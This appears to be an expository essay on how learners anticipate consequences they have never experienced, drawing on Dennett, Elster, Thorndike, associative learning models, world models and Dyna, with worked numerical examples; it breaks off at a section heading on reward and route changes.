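# Foresight and learning from past outcomes: what a learning system needs to anticipate consequences it has never experienced

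## What it means to anticipate something never experienced

In the study of learning, foresight means using a predicted result to choose an action that the learner has never tried. The alternative is to learn from results that have already happened. For example, suppose one animal walks off a cliff, survives the fall and afterwards keeps away from edges, while another keeps away although it has never fallen. An observer could not tell them apart by their later behaviour, but the first animal learned to avoid edges through an accident that might have killed it.

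Backward-looking adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes only from outcomes that have already occurred. Examples include natural selection and the simple learning in which an animal repeats actions that brought food and stops those that brought pain. Foresight means using the predicted outcome of an untried action to decide what to do.

An animal that has never fallen may avoid a cliff without having foresight, as human infants show. Mothers report that babies who have just started crawling would plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody watched, but that they avoid drop-offs within two to four weeks. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, report that experiments on the visual cliff, a table whose clear top extends over a visible drop, find the same change. Falls do not explain it, since the link between having fallen and avoiding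 heights is weak or absent. They propose that crawling teaches infants to sense their own movement from the flow of the visual scene, after which a drop makes them feel unsteady. If that is right, an infant who has never fallen can avoid an edge because it has come to feel bad, without predicting a fall.

### The vocabulary of reward and prediction

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A reward is a number that can be positive or negative. The learner's policy is the rule, learned or built in, that maps a situation to an action. Many learners also store a value for each action or situation. This is a learned number that reflects how good the action or situation has proved, but doesn't record what it leads to.

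Suppose a robot on a flat roof keeps one number for each thing it can do at the edge. All the numbers start at 0, and after each try the robot corrects the relevant one by a tenth of its error:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Stepping off and turning back both start with a value of 0, so they look equally good. If stepping off brings a reward of −100, one fall lowers its value to −10, and turning back now looks better. The formula doesn't change the value of an action the robot has never taken. Practical systems reduce this limitation by sharing values between similar situations and by passing value back from an outcome to the steps that led to it, but they still start from outcomes that some attempt has produced. The −10 also doesn't record what went wrong, such as the height or a wet surface.

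A world model is an internal model that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. A robot with a world model can predict, on its first visit to a roof, that stepping forward at the edge would land it on the pavement below, and turn back. Planning means predicting the results of several actions and choosing among them. Planning works in this case only if the model correctly predicts what happens at edges and the robot can judge that the pavement is a bad place to land.

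### Dennett's four creatures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted minds by where actions are tested. He started from the premise, in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974), that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming intelligence somewhere else. Darwin's theory shows how to avoid this, because blind variation followed by selection produces good design without a designer. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), Dennett arranged four forms of that process in what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test.

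Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection eliminates the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out various actions during their lives and repeat those that their built-in reinforcers favour. Popperian creatures test actions internally and discard the worst before acting, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools that others designed, above all words, in these internal tests.

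The weakness of the Skinnerian method is that an early error can be fatal. Other errors can leave the learner alive but in a trap, a bad state it can never escape. A learner that relies on trial and error can discover a trap only by entering it.

A Popperian creature needs some way to test actions other than trying them in the world. Dennett proposes an inner environment that contains a good deal of accurate information about the outer one. It need not be a replica. It must contain information about what a stove does to fingers, in a form that can stop the hand, but it doesn't need an internal stove that burns an internal finger. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett compares a flight simulator with a book that tells pilots what may happen in the cockpit. The book may teach less well, but it also spares them from learning by crashing. He adds that the information may be inherited or acquired,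 so a Popperian creature need not have learned its model.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett calls his four types of creature "cartoons or caricatures" and describes others that fall between them. For example, a rat that feels sick once after eating a food will avoid that food from then on (the Garcia effect). The rat learns much faster than it would by ordinary trial and error, but it relies on an association with smell that experimenters can easily exploit to fool it. Dennett regards this as a simple substitute for a model.

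In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts much of this account but objects to arranging it as a tower. He points out that the tower leaves out classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one perceived event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell preceded food. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn this way. This learning requires no action or reward, so it does not fit generate-and-test. It also lets an animal predict events without guiding its choices. An animal limited to it might learn that food follows when a lever goes down, but that knowledge would not make it press the lever.

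Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett defines Popperian creatures too broadly. Dennett sometimes includes any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter its first attempts, a standard that fish meet. Godfrey-Smith replies that a conditioned worm would meet it too, so the standard no longer requires an internal test. In his view, a Popperian creature must work out what would happen if it did a certain thing. He is sure only that people can do this, though he thinks it possible that some mammals and birds can too. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan reserves the capacity for humans. She holds that mice, for instance, seem to act only on past experience and on the opportunities for action that they currently perceive.

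Godfrey-Smith's last objection is that the tower becomes a network above the Skinnerian level, where abstraction, causal reasoning, mental maps and imitation may each arise without the others. Tortoises and stingrays imitate, for example, but nobody has shown that they plan. This seems his most useful correction, because it means that the question "does this animal have foresight?" may have no single answer. An animal could foresee where a new route ends but not what would happen if it altered a mechanism. The requirement that a creature actually assess consequences also matches the definition of foresight above, and it excludes an infant who backs away from an edge only because the edge feels bad.

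### Accepting a loss now for a gain later

The social theorist Jon Elster distinguished adaptation from foresight by what each can reach. Suppose three positions in a row have payoffs of 3, 2 and 7, and an agent starts at the 3 and can move only between neighbours. If it moves only when the next step is an improvement, it stays at the 3 and collects 30 over ten rounds. If it accepts the 2 for one round and then holds the 7 for nine, it collects 65.

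Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, argues that natural selection is a climber of this sort. He pictures a population as a machine that receives small random mutations. If a mutation helps its first bearer leave more offspring, it spreads until every member has it, while a harmful one disappears. When every available mutation would be harmful, the population has reached a local maximum, the top of the nearest hill, even if other hills are higher. The population cannot cross the 2 to reach the 7, because a benefit that does not yet exist has no effect on who reproduces now.

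Elster calls the missing capacity the use of indirect strategies, and he pairs it with waiting. Suppose a position worth 3 leads either to one worth 5 or to one worth 7, with no path from the 5 to the 7. If the mutation worth 5 appears first, it spreads, and the 7 can no longer be reached. People can decline the 5 and wait for the 7. They also invest, giving up consumption now for more later, and they grant patents, which slow the spread of inventions so that more will be made.

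Elster's claim is about what one may presume. He grants that selection sometimes reaches the highest peak, for example when the environment changes and a structure that evolved for one use turns out to serve another, but he counts this as luck. He also believes that human foresight is itself a product of selection. The hill-climbing picture, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced, is a simplification. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* notes that populations climb only under particular conditions and usually not by the steepest route. A population may therefore cross the 2, but not because of the 7 beyond it.

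An individual reward learner can do better than Elster's machine. It may step onto the 2 while exploring at random, find the 7, and from then on treat the 2 as the way there. But it has to reach the 7 once before the 7 can influence its choices. A foresighted agent gives up the 3 on its first visit because it predicts the 7, which is a risk. With two rounds to play, staying earns 6. Moving earns 2 and then 7 if the prediction is right, or 2 and 2 again if there is no way on from the 2. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, moving has an expected total of 4 + 5p, which beats 6 only when p is above 0.4. When p is below 0.4, the short-sighted climber makes the better choice.

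### Whose experience is missing

"Without prior experience" can mean several things, because a learner has three sources of experience: what it has undergone itself, what selection has built into it from its ancestors (inherited experience), and what it has learned from others' accounts (reported experience).

The psychologists Gibson and Walk concluded that animals and human infants avoid a drop as soon as they can be tested. Anderson and colleagues reject this conclusion for infants. Where it holds, the individual has no experience of its own, but falls in earlier generations shaped its behaviour, so the adaptation, like any other, reflects past outcomes. It is also limited by the conditions in which it evolved. Dennett recounts an experiment in which the ethologist L. Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers. The beavers, which hate that sound, plastered the loudspeakers with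 mud. In a stream, the same reaction leads them to repair dams, which looks like engineering.

Adults can learn of a danger from a sentence. Learning from reports begins in infancy, if a mother's expression counts as a report. In one experiment, 12-month-olds reached the edge of a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres while their mothers stood on the far side. When the mother looked happy, 74% crossed, and when she looked afraid, none did. *Decisions at the Brink*, which describes the experiment, warns that several problems limit what it shows about infants' use of such signals.

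Before anyone can learn from others what an action leads to, somebody has to find it out. A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Godfrey-Smith describes, mixes individuals who learn by trial and error with others who copy. While copiers are rare they do well, because they avoid the effort and risk of trial and error. As they multiply in a changing environment, more and more of them copy behaviour that no longer works. When the two types reach a balance, the average member of the population is no better off than if everyone learned by trial and error. Human reports can also contain a warning about something nobody has yet tried, which takes foresight from the author even though the reader may not need any.

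### Four kinds of novelty

It also matters how the untried action differs from what the learner knows. The categories below are this report's own, and other writers divide the cases differently.

A *new combination* is a sequence the learner has never carried out, though it has experienced each step. Someone who has walked from home to the station, and on another day from the station to the library, can work out how to walk from home to the library. To do this, the learner needs to know where each step leads.

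A *new case* is a situation or action that a learner has not met but that resembles ones it has. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar hire car expects the brake pedal to slow it. Similarly, bees trained to choose the larger of two objects pick the larger of a new pair, even when they have not seen those sizes before. The learner needs a sense of which similarities matter, because an object in the new pair can closely resemble the old correct choice and now be the wrong one.

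A *new intervention* is an action that changes how outcomes come about in a way the learner has never tried or seen. Godfrey-Smith borrows the example of an animal that sees the wind move a branch and fruit fall. The animal can learn to look for fruit on windy days, or it can realise that it could also bring fruit down by shaking the branch. To realise this, it has to treat the branch's movement as the cause of the fall, because noticing that wind and fruit go together doesn't settle whether shaking will work.

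A *new kind of outcome* is a result unlike any the learner has experienced, so the learner is unsure what it will be like or how good it will be. A child about to taste an olive for the first time may know that the olive will go into their mouth and release a taste, but have no idea whether they will like it.

These kinds of novelty can overlap. Shaking a tree is a new intervention for an animal that has only watched the wind shake trees, but a new case for one that has shaken other trees. Success with one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence about another, and experimenters have to establish what their subjects had already experienced.

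### What the data cannot supply

Even direct experience of a fall does not determine what to learn from it. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, imagines having just gone over a cliff after moving his left leg forward. He could resolve never again to move that leg forward, never to walk before supper, or never to walk while daffodils are in bloom. All three rules fit the accident, so to choose the sensible one he must already have some idea of which features of the event matter. Backward-looking adaptation therefore also relies on an assumption when it is applied to a second cliff.

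This is an instance of the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. People expect the future to resemble the past. They can point out that it always has, but that supports a claim about tomorrow only if the future resembles the past. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Hume called this assumption the uniformity of nature and held that people make it implicitly, without a valid argument for it.

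The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, are a modern mathematical form of the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with porridge. Each morning for three days a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. Fix any prediction rule, however clever or silly. For every pattern of hits and misses there is exactly one history that produces it, so the rule is wrong in none of its predictions in one history, in a third of them in three histories, in two thirds in three more, and in all of them in the last. The average over the eight is

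(0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2

"Tomorrow will be like today" scores one half, and so does "tomorrow will be the opposite of today".

Another version is closer to the question of untried actions. Suppose temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values, determine whether a bowl is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six. The other two could turn out in four ways, all consistent with what it has tasted. Any guess about them will be right about both in one of the four cases, right about one in two cases, and right about neither in one. The average error is again one half, so perfect knowledge of the first six does not favour any guess about the other two.

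This implies that foresight is impossible only if every possible world is given equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing justifies the equal weighting and that it amounts to assuming that learning cannot work. Under it, each morning's bowl is an independent coin toss. They argue that a more modest result still holds. No method that uses data alone succeeds in every possible world, and every such method has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. They add that many standard methods take an explicit model as an input alongside the data. One can then show that the method does well relative to that model, but this leaves open whether the model suits the world.

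The assumption can be quite general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, and to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that incorporates this preference. This requires the environment to have some structure but doesn't specify what kind. That is still an assumption, and a learner at the edge of a roof with no time to experiment is likely to need a more specific one, such as that unsupported things fall. The learner may have inherited this assumption, heard it from others, or inferred it from earlier experience using other assumptions.

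### Four views of what foresight requires

Disagreements about foresight are largely about what a learner needs besides a record of past outcomes, and there are four main views. The first is that it needs nothing else, because selection over generations and reward within a lifetime can produce everything that passes for foresight if experience is sufficient and varied. The second is that a learner needs a world model, so that it can predict where untried actions would lead and compare them before it acts. The third is that such predictions fail when an action changes how outcomes come about, unless the learner has a causal model, which represents what causes what. The fourth is that a learner cannot know what some outcomes are like, or how valuable they are, until it has experienced them, whatever model it has.

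## The view that learning from past outcomes is enough

The view that learning from past outcomes is enough can mean two things. One is that every ability to look ahead came from trial and error, either the individual's own or its ancestors'. The other is that an individual relies only on what it learned from past outcomes when it acts, so an animal that remembers only how well things turned out can still behave as if it looked ahead. The second claim is much stronger, and an argument for the first does not establish it.

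### Thorndike's law of effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the view its classic form in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Under his law of effect, when an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses that satisfaction accompanies or closely follows become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation returns. Responses that lead to discomfort become less firmly connected. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach, and only observation can show for certain which states those are. He counted drunkenness among them, so a satisfying state need not benefit the animal.

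Thorndike added a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, and claimed that the two laws account for all learning. In his view, thinking of an action's result cannot by itself produce the action. He explained even imitation by these laws, arguing that a child learns to say "mama" largely because adults reward babbling that sounds like it.

He also noticed that delay weakens learning, which matters a great deal for foresight. He imagined four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn to escape from the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the fourth. An electric shock ten or twenty seconds after a wrong turn has little or no effect on the tendency to make that turn again. The benefits of preparation nearly always come late, so a law that works only over seconds could not explain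 why animals prepare.

Thorndike proposed a law of analogy for unfamiliar situations. A learner with no established response to a situation may respond as it would to a similar one. He said little about what makes two situations similar.

### Thinking as internal trial and error

The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the law of effect to thought in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that any real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping those selected. The variations are "blind" in that they are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed, but they need not be random or equally likely.

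Campbell argued that a planner avoids bad options by trying them on a substitute for the world, so planning is not a counterexample to this view. A ship without radar could find a rock by sailing into it. Radar sends pulses in every direction, most of which meet nothing, and an echo takes the place of a collision. The search is as blind as before, but it is much less dangerous. Eyes do the same for an animal that would otherwise have to bump into things, and memory lets a person explore a place without going there. The substitute is useful only if it matches the world, and earlier trial and error produced that match, through evolution for eyes and through experience for memories. *Without Miracles* presents this idea under the heading *Thought as Substitute Trial and Error*.

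Dennett gives a general argument for the same conclusion in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). Learning leaves a system with a new design, and the information that picks out this design from all others must come from somewhere. If it comes entirely from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program, the system has not learned. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the credit belongs to whatever produced the old design. In the remaining cases, something arbitrary within the system or in its surroundings contributes to the new design. Arbitrary contributions will improve a design more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, which means it learns by generating and testing.

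Dennett accepts the objection that good thinkers can be highly selective about which options they generate. A chess master, for example, considers a few strong moves and never looks at the rest. But Dennett argues that this selectivity itself came from learning or natural selection, and so from trial and error. He draws the odd but reasonable conclusion that nobody can tell by inspecting a stroke of genius whether the thinker invented something just then or relied on earlier inventions.

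Classical conditioning, which Godfrey-Smith found missing from Dennett's tower, is a harder case because the animal tries nothing out. Dennett's argument can cover it, since he holds that an arbitrary input from outside plays much the same role as a candidate generated inside. But "trial and error" then includes any learning from evidence the learner did not arrange, which makes the claim that all learning is trial and error much less informative.

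Critics have also attacked Campbell's account of creative thought. Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch changes the standard by which an artist judges the next, so a series of sketches is unlike a generation of organisms competing under the same conditions. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute has lasted more than half a century because neither side defined "blindness". He proposes to describe an idea by how likely it was to arise, how useful it proved, and how much its creator knew in advance about its usefulness. This advance knowledge is close to foresight, and a creator can have more or less of it.

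Campbell and Dennett make a good case about the origins of foresight, but they give no reason to think that a learner can do without a model. Campbell's substitutes and Dennett's inner environment are both ways to find out what an action would lead to before taking it.

### Using the world in place of a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine could manage without a model of the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He was criticizing robots that mapped a room and planned a route on the map before moving, by which time somebody might have moved a chair. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple reactions that each connected sensors directly to motors.

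One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The part that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm, but it sent the arm no message. Instead, the arm started reaching when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. Together these reactions looked like a plan to fetch a can, although Herbert contained no description of a can being fetched.

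Brooks's argument works well for hazards that a sensor can detect in time. A robot with a downward-facing sensor can stop at the edge of a roof without predicting a fall. The designers also did much of the learning for the robot Herbert, by building robots and seeing what went wrong. Cases are harder when nothing present shows what is coming, as when a tool will be useful only tomorrow. The world cannot serve as a model of a state it is not yet in, so a machine without a model of its own would need some present sign of the later benefit.

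### How stored values come to look ahead

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, show how an animal could acquire such a sign. They start from conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that has often heard a click before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click. Conditioned reinforcement also reduces Thorndike's problem of delay, because a click can immediately follow an action even if food comes later.

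Their model stores two learned numbers. One, written *v*, is the value of doing a certain action in a certain situation. The other, *w*, is the value of the situation itself, which in an experiment may be a stimulus such as the sight of a tool. A third number, *u*, is the reward that evolution has attached to a situation, such as the taste of food. Suppose an animal in situation S does B and finds itself in situation S′. Then:

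change in *v*(S, B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S, B)]

change in *w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

The learning rate α sets how far each number moves, and it can differ between equations. Both numbers move towards the same target, which is the immediate reward plus the learned value of what the animal has reached. That learned value reflects what has usually followed.

Suppose an ape takes a tool, uses it and gets food worth 10. α is 0.1 in both equations, and all other values start at 0. On the first pass, taking the tool leads to holding it, which has no value yet, so the value of taking it stays at 0. The ape then uses the tool and gets food, which raises the value of holding the tool to 0.1 × 10 = 1. On the second pass, holding the tool is already worth 1, so the value of taking it rises to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The ape gets food again, and the value of holding the tool rises to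 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. On the third pass, the value of taking the tool rises to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1.9 − 0.1) = 0.28.

| After pass | Value of holding the tool | Value of taking the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.28 |

After twenty passes, the value of taking the tool is about 6.1 and still rising towards 10, although no reward directly follows taking it. The ape has a value for each action and tends to choose the action with the highest, without predicting food when it sees the tool. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) used this rule to simulate experiments that researchers had presented as evidence of planning in apes and ravens.

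The rule can also produce patience. Enquist and colleagues simulated an animal that could take a reward of 1 immediately or accept a small penalty and wait for a reward of 5. At first it mostly took the small reward. After it had waited a few times by chance and received the larger reward, the situation that followed waiting gained value, and the animal learned to wait. A reward learner can learn in the same way to go through the 2 in Elster's example to reach the 7.

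How long such learning takes depends heavily on luck and circumstances. If an animal has ten possible actions at each of four steps, only one is right each time, and any mistake sends it back to the start, it will need at least 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 attempts on average. Enquist and colleagues acknowledge that every learning mechanism has this limit, because the animal has to find the reward by chance before it can learn from it.

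An animal can shorten the search by learning the last step first. A squirrel can do this when it finds a hazelnut with a cracked shell, as sometimes happens. Animal trainers teach the last step first deliberately, and the time needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Inherited tendencies can also shorten the search. If they lead a hungry squirrel holding a nut to try only five of its ten actions, the number of four-step sequences falls from 10,000 to 625.

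Enquist and colleagues conclude that associative learning with this kind of genetic help may explain how optimal behaviour develops in most, if not all, non-human animals. Their mathematics supports the more modest claim that, with enough experience, the learning rule comes close to the best behaviour in a wide class of environments. It is fair to ask anyone who claims foresight in an animal to first rule out learning from past rewards. But the fact that a simple rule could produce a behaviour is weak evidence that it did, particularly if the animal had too few attempts for the rule to work.

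### Preparation that individuals inherit

Bacteria prepare for events without having learned anything in their own lifetimes. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings become warmer and then, further down the gut, lose their oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that warming alone makes the bacteria turn down genes they use for respiration with oxygen, before oxygen runs short. When the researchers grew bacteria in conditions where warmth came with more oxygen instead of less, the bacteria lost much of this response in under a hundred generations.

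Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar case in 2009. *E. coli* in the gut usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Lactose switches on some of the genes for digesting maltose, but not the reverse. If this were just a general response to sugar, we would expect maltose to switch on the lactose genes too. Bacteria that had lived on lactose without maltose for several hundred generations prepared less strongly for maltose.

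When one event was followed by another, bacteria that prepared for the second in time left more descendants. Those descendants now prepare after the first event whether or not the second is about to follow, without comparing actions or working out what will happen.

The visual cliff experiments that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960 are a more familiar example. Chicks less than a day old stepped onto the shallow side and avoided the deep one, and goat kids and lambs did the same as soon as they could stand. Rats raised in the dark also preferred the shallow side when first tested in the light, so they had not learned to avoid drops from seeing them. Kittens raised in the dark showed no preference at first but acquired one over about a week in the light. Human infants seem to need experience of crawling, as Anderson and colleagues argue.

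The goats also showed how inflexible an inherited response can be. When the experimenters put a kid on the glass above the drop, it stiffened its front legs and would not walk, although its feet were on a solid surface. Repeated contact with the glass did not change this. An animal that predicted the result of its next step from what it had felt underfoot should have learned to walk across.

Examples like these suggest that evolution can prepare an animal only for conditions its ancestors met. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry accept that selection cannot favour a trait because of a future benefit, but they argue that evolution can still prepare animals for new conditions. A neural network also changes only in response to past examples, yet it can classify pictures it has never seen because it picks up regularities that old and new pictures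 share.

Watson and Szathmáry argue that the regulatory connections between genes can pick up regularities in a similar way. Suppose that some of a species' past environments favoured long legs and others short ones, but front and hind legs always had to match. Selection will tend to favour lineages in which the same genes control both pairs, because their offspring more often have matching legs. If a new environment then favours legs longer than any before, one mutation can lengthen all four, whereas a species whose front and hind legs vary separately would need two. The first species' past has made useful variations more likely in the new environment, although nothing in the species predicted that environment. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017), by Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues, reports simulations in which evolved gene networks combined familiar parts into wholes that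 selection had never favoured.

The argument depends on new environments having the same structure as the old ones. If long hind legs and short front legs became an advantage, as for a kangaroo, the genes shared by the front and hind legs would hinder adaptation. These shared genes act as an inductive bias, which every learner needs, and selection produced it. I think this is the best evidence that adaptation based on past outcomes can cope with something new, although the new environment must still fit a pattern present in past ones.

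### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a general fault in learning by repeating success, which they call the "hot stove effect". A learner that drops whatever has gone badly stops collecting information about it, so it never finds out if the bad result was just bad luck.

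Suppose a risky option pays 3 or −1 with equal chance and a safe one always pays 0. The risky option pays 1 on average, so it is the better choice over many rounds. A learner tries it first, then always chooses the option with the better average so far. Half the time the first result is −1, which puts the risky option's average below 0, so the learner switches to the safe option and never returns. Even if the first result is 3, four losses in a row would make it switch. Overall, the learner eventually abandons the better option about 54% of the time, assuming it stays with the risky option when the averages are equal.

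A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and further results correct the error, but a learner that underrates an option avoids it and so gets no results that could correct the error. Denrell and March show that this asymmetry biases learning and competitive selection against both risky and new alternatives. A person or an organisation can therefore look averse to risk without disliking it. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, similarly argues that firms' pattern of risk taking may reflect only that they avoid activities with poor past results.

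The obvious remedy is more exploration. A learner that picks an option at random one time in ten will keep sampling the risky one, and its average for that option will eventually approach 1. Slower learning also helps, provided that the learner does not always choose the option with the higher value. Under the choice rule that Enquist and colleagues use, with their setting for the simulation of waiting, a learner with a stored value of −1 for the risky option chooses it about 12% of the time. If it learns at a rate of 0.1, the same loss lowers the value only to −0.1, and it still chooses the risky option about 45% of the time. Denrell and March point out that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. Exploration does not help when one bad try is fatal, and there are now theorems about this problem.

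Defenders can also appeal to generalisation between similar cases. Suppose the learner meets ten risky options of the same kind, tries each once and pools the results. The chance that the pooled average falls below 0 is 5.5%, compared with 50% for a single try. A learner that generalises in this way may choose well among options it has never tried, but it first needs some way to tell which options are of the same kind.

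Dennett makes this point against B. F. Skinner using one of Skinner's own examples, in which a man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet at gunpoint. A follower of Skinner must say that something similar happened to the man before and that handing things over was rewarded. But most earlier threats may have called for an apology, and he does not apologise to the robber. Dennett argues that the man has learned something more general, that to be safe he should do what he believes the person threatening him wants. A defender can answer that the man's sense of similarity also came from past outcomes. That may be true, but the explanation then relies on information about people and what they want, as well as a record of which responses were rewarded.

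Whether the learner can combine familiar steps into a new sequence depends on the order in which it experienced them. Suppose it walks from home to the station and, separately, from the station to the library, and only the library is rewarding. If it walks from the station to the library first, the station gains value. The later walk from home to the station then raises the value of setting out, and the learner may complete a journey it has never made as a whole. If it walks from home to the station first, the station gains value too late, and setting out from home keeps a value of 0 until the learner happens to walk to the station again. Someone who remembers where each walk leads can work out the journey in either case.

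New interventions are harder still. An animal that has seen fruit fall when the wind moves a branch may come to value a moving branch, but the learning rule gives no value to shaking a branch until the animal has done it. For new kinds of outcome, built-in rewards can make a sweet fruit attractive to an animal that has never eaten anything sweet, but only once the animal tastes it, which is too late if the fruit is poisonous.

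## The view that foresight needs a world model

Stored values leave out what an action leads to, and supporters of world models think that foresight is impossible without this information.

Suppose a learner can leave its starting point through two doors. The left door leads to room A, which contains a reward of 1, and the right door leads to room B, which is empty. The learner tries both doors until its stored values are 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Later, someone places it directly in room B, where it now finds a reward of 5.

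Back at the start, a learner that relies on stored values goes left. It may now value room B at 5, but its value for going right is still 0 and will change only after another trip through the right door. A planner predicts that the right door leads to room B, computes a value of 5 for going right, and goes right immediately. Neither learner has previously gone through the right door and then collected the 5.

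The stored-value learner can recover by exploring. If it picks a door at random one time in ten, it goes right on one visit in twenty. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for going right rises to 0.5, 0.95 and 1.36 over three trips through the right door, so it needs about 60 visits to the start before it prefers that door.

The delay matters more when the outcome is bad. Suppose room B is still empty and the learner finds a wasps' nest in room A, so it now values room A at −5. Going left still has a stored value of 1, so the learner walks back into the nest twice before that value falls below 0. A planner that had found the nest would turn right on its next trip.

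### Craik, Rosen and LeCun

The psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. He began with the example of an engineer designing a bridge. The engineer translates the bridge into numbers, calculates further numbers from them, and translates the result back into a prediction that the bridge will bear a train, without having to build several bridges and send a train over each. Craik suggested that the brain does something similar with patterns of nerve activity.

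Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the original in the respects that matter. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys on levers to combine oscillations so that the result closely follows the water level, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. A model of the two rooms needs to represent only where each door leads and what each room contains. Craik thought that animals model the world on a more restricted scale, which lets them avoid a danger before it comes instead of learning to avoid it through "repeated bitter experience". He presented this as a hypothesis and called the anatomical evidence for it scanty.

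The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a much broader claim in *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), which he wrote in 1979. He argued that a system can anticipate by responding now to a prediction it makes now. Under a stricter definition, an anticipatory system's present changes would depend on the future itself, which scientists rule out because causes come before effects. FoAM's wiki page *Anticipatory Systems* quotes his definition of an anticipatory system as a natural system with an internal predictive model of itself and its environment, which changes state "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant".

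Rosen held that much, if not most, biological behaviour is of this kind, from molecules upwards. He set aside how a model arises and whether it is any good. On a generous reading, his definition covers the bacteria that prepare for maltose when they meet lactose. Those bacteria do not compare possible actions, so Rosen's anticipation includes much that is not foresight.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun applied this view to machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He pointed out that a self-driving system that learns by reward may need thousands of trials to discover that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas a person learning to drive already knows enough about how objects move to slow down. LeCun proposed that machines acquire this background knowledge mainly by watching. His design has a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, a cost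 module that scores the predicted states, and an actor that looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

He also proposed that the model should not predict every detail. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder summarises each image as a set of numbers, and the model predicts the next summary instead of the next image. This lets it follow a moving ball and ignore the exact position of each leaf on a tree. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a further part of the proposal, in which the machine predicts at several levels and over several timescales.

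### Learning from simulated steps

A learner can have a world model and still choose its actions by stored values. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced a method called Dyna, in which the learner records what each real action led to. Between real steps, it picks situations and actions from this record, looks up the predicted result, and corrects its stored values as if it had just taken that action.

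Dyna solves the two-room problem without any extra real trips. The learner simulates going right, its model predicts room B, and the value of going right rises to 0.5. After three simulated trips the value is 1.36, and at the next real choice the learner goes right. In a small maze from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a learner without simulated steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps after each real one it needed about five runs, and with fifty it needed about three.

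This makes foresight harder to recognise from outside. When the Dyna learner goes right, it only compares two stored numbers, like an animal in the model of Enquist and colleagues. But one of those numbers came from a prediction about a sequence it had never carried out, so the choice still fits the definition of foresight. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes between current planners that simulate possible actions when they have to choose and systems that use simulated experience to train a policy that later acts without looking ahead.

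### When the reward changes and when the route changes

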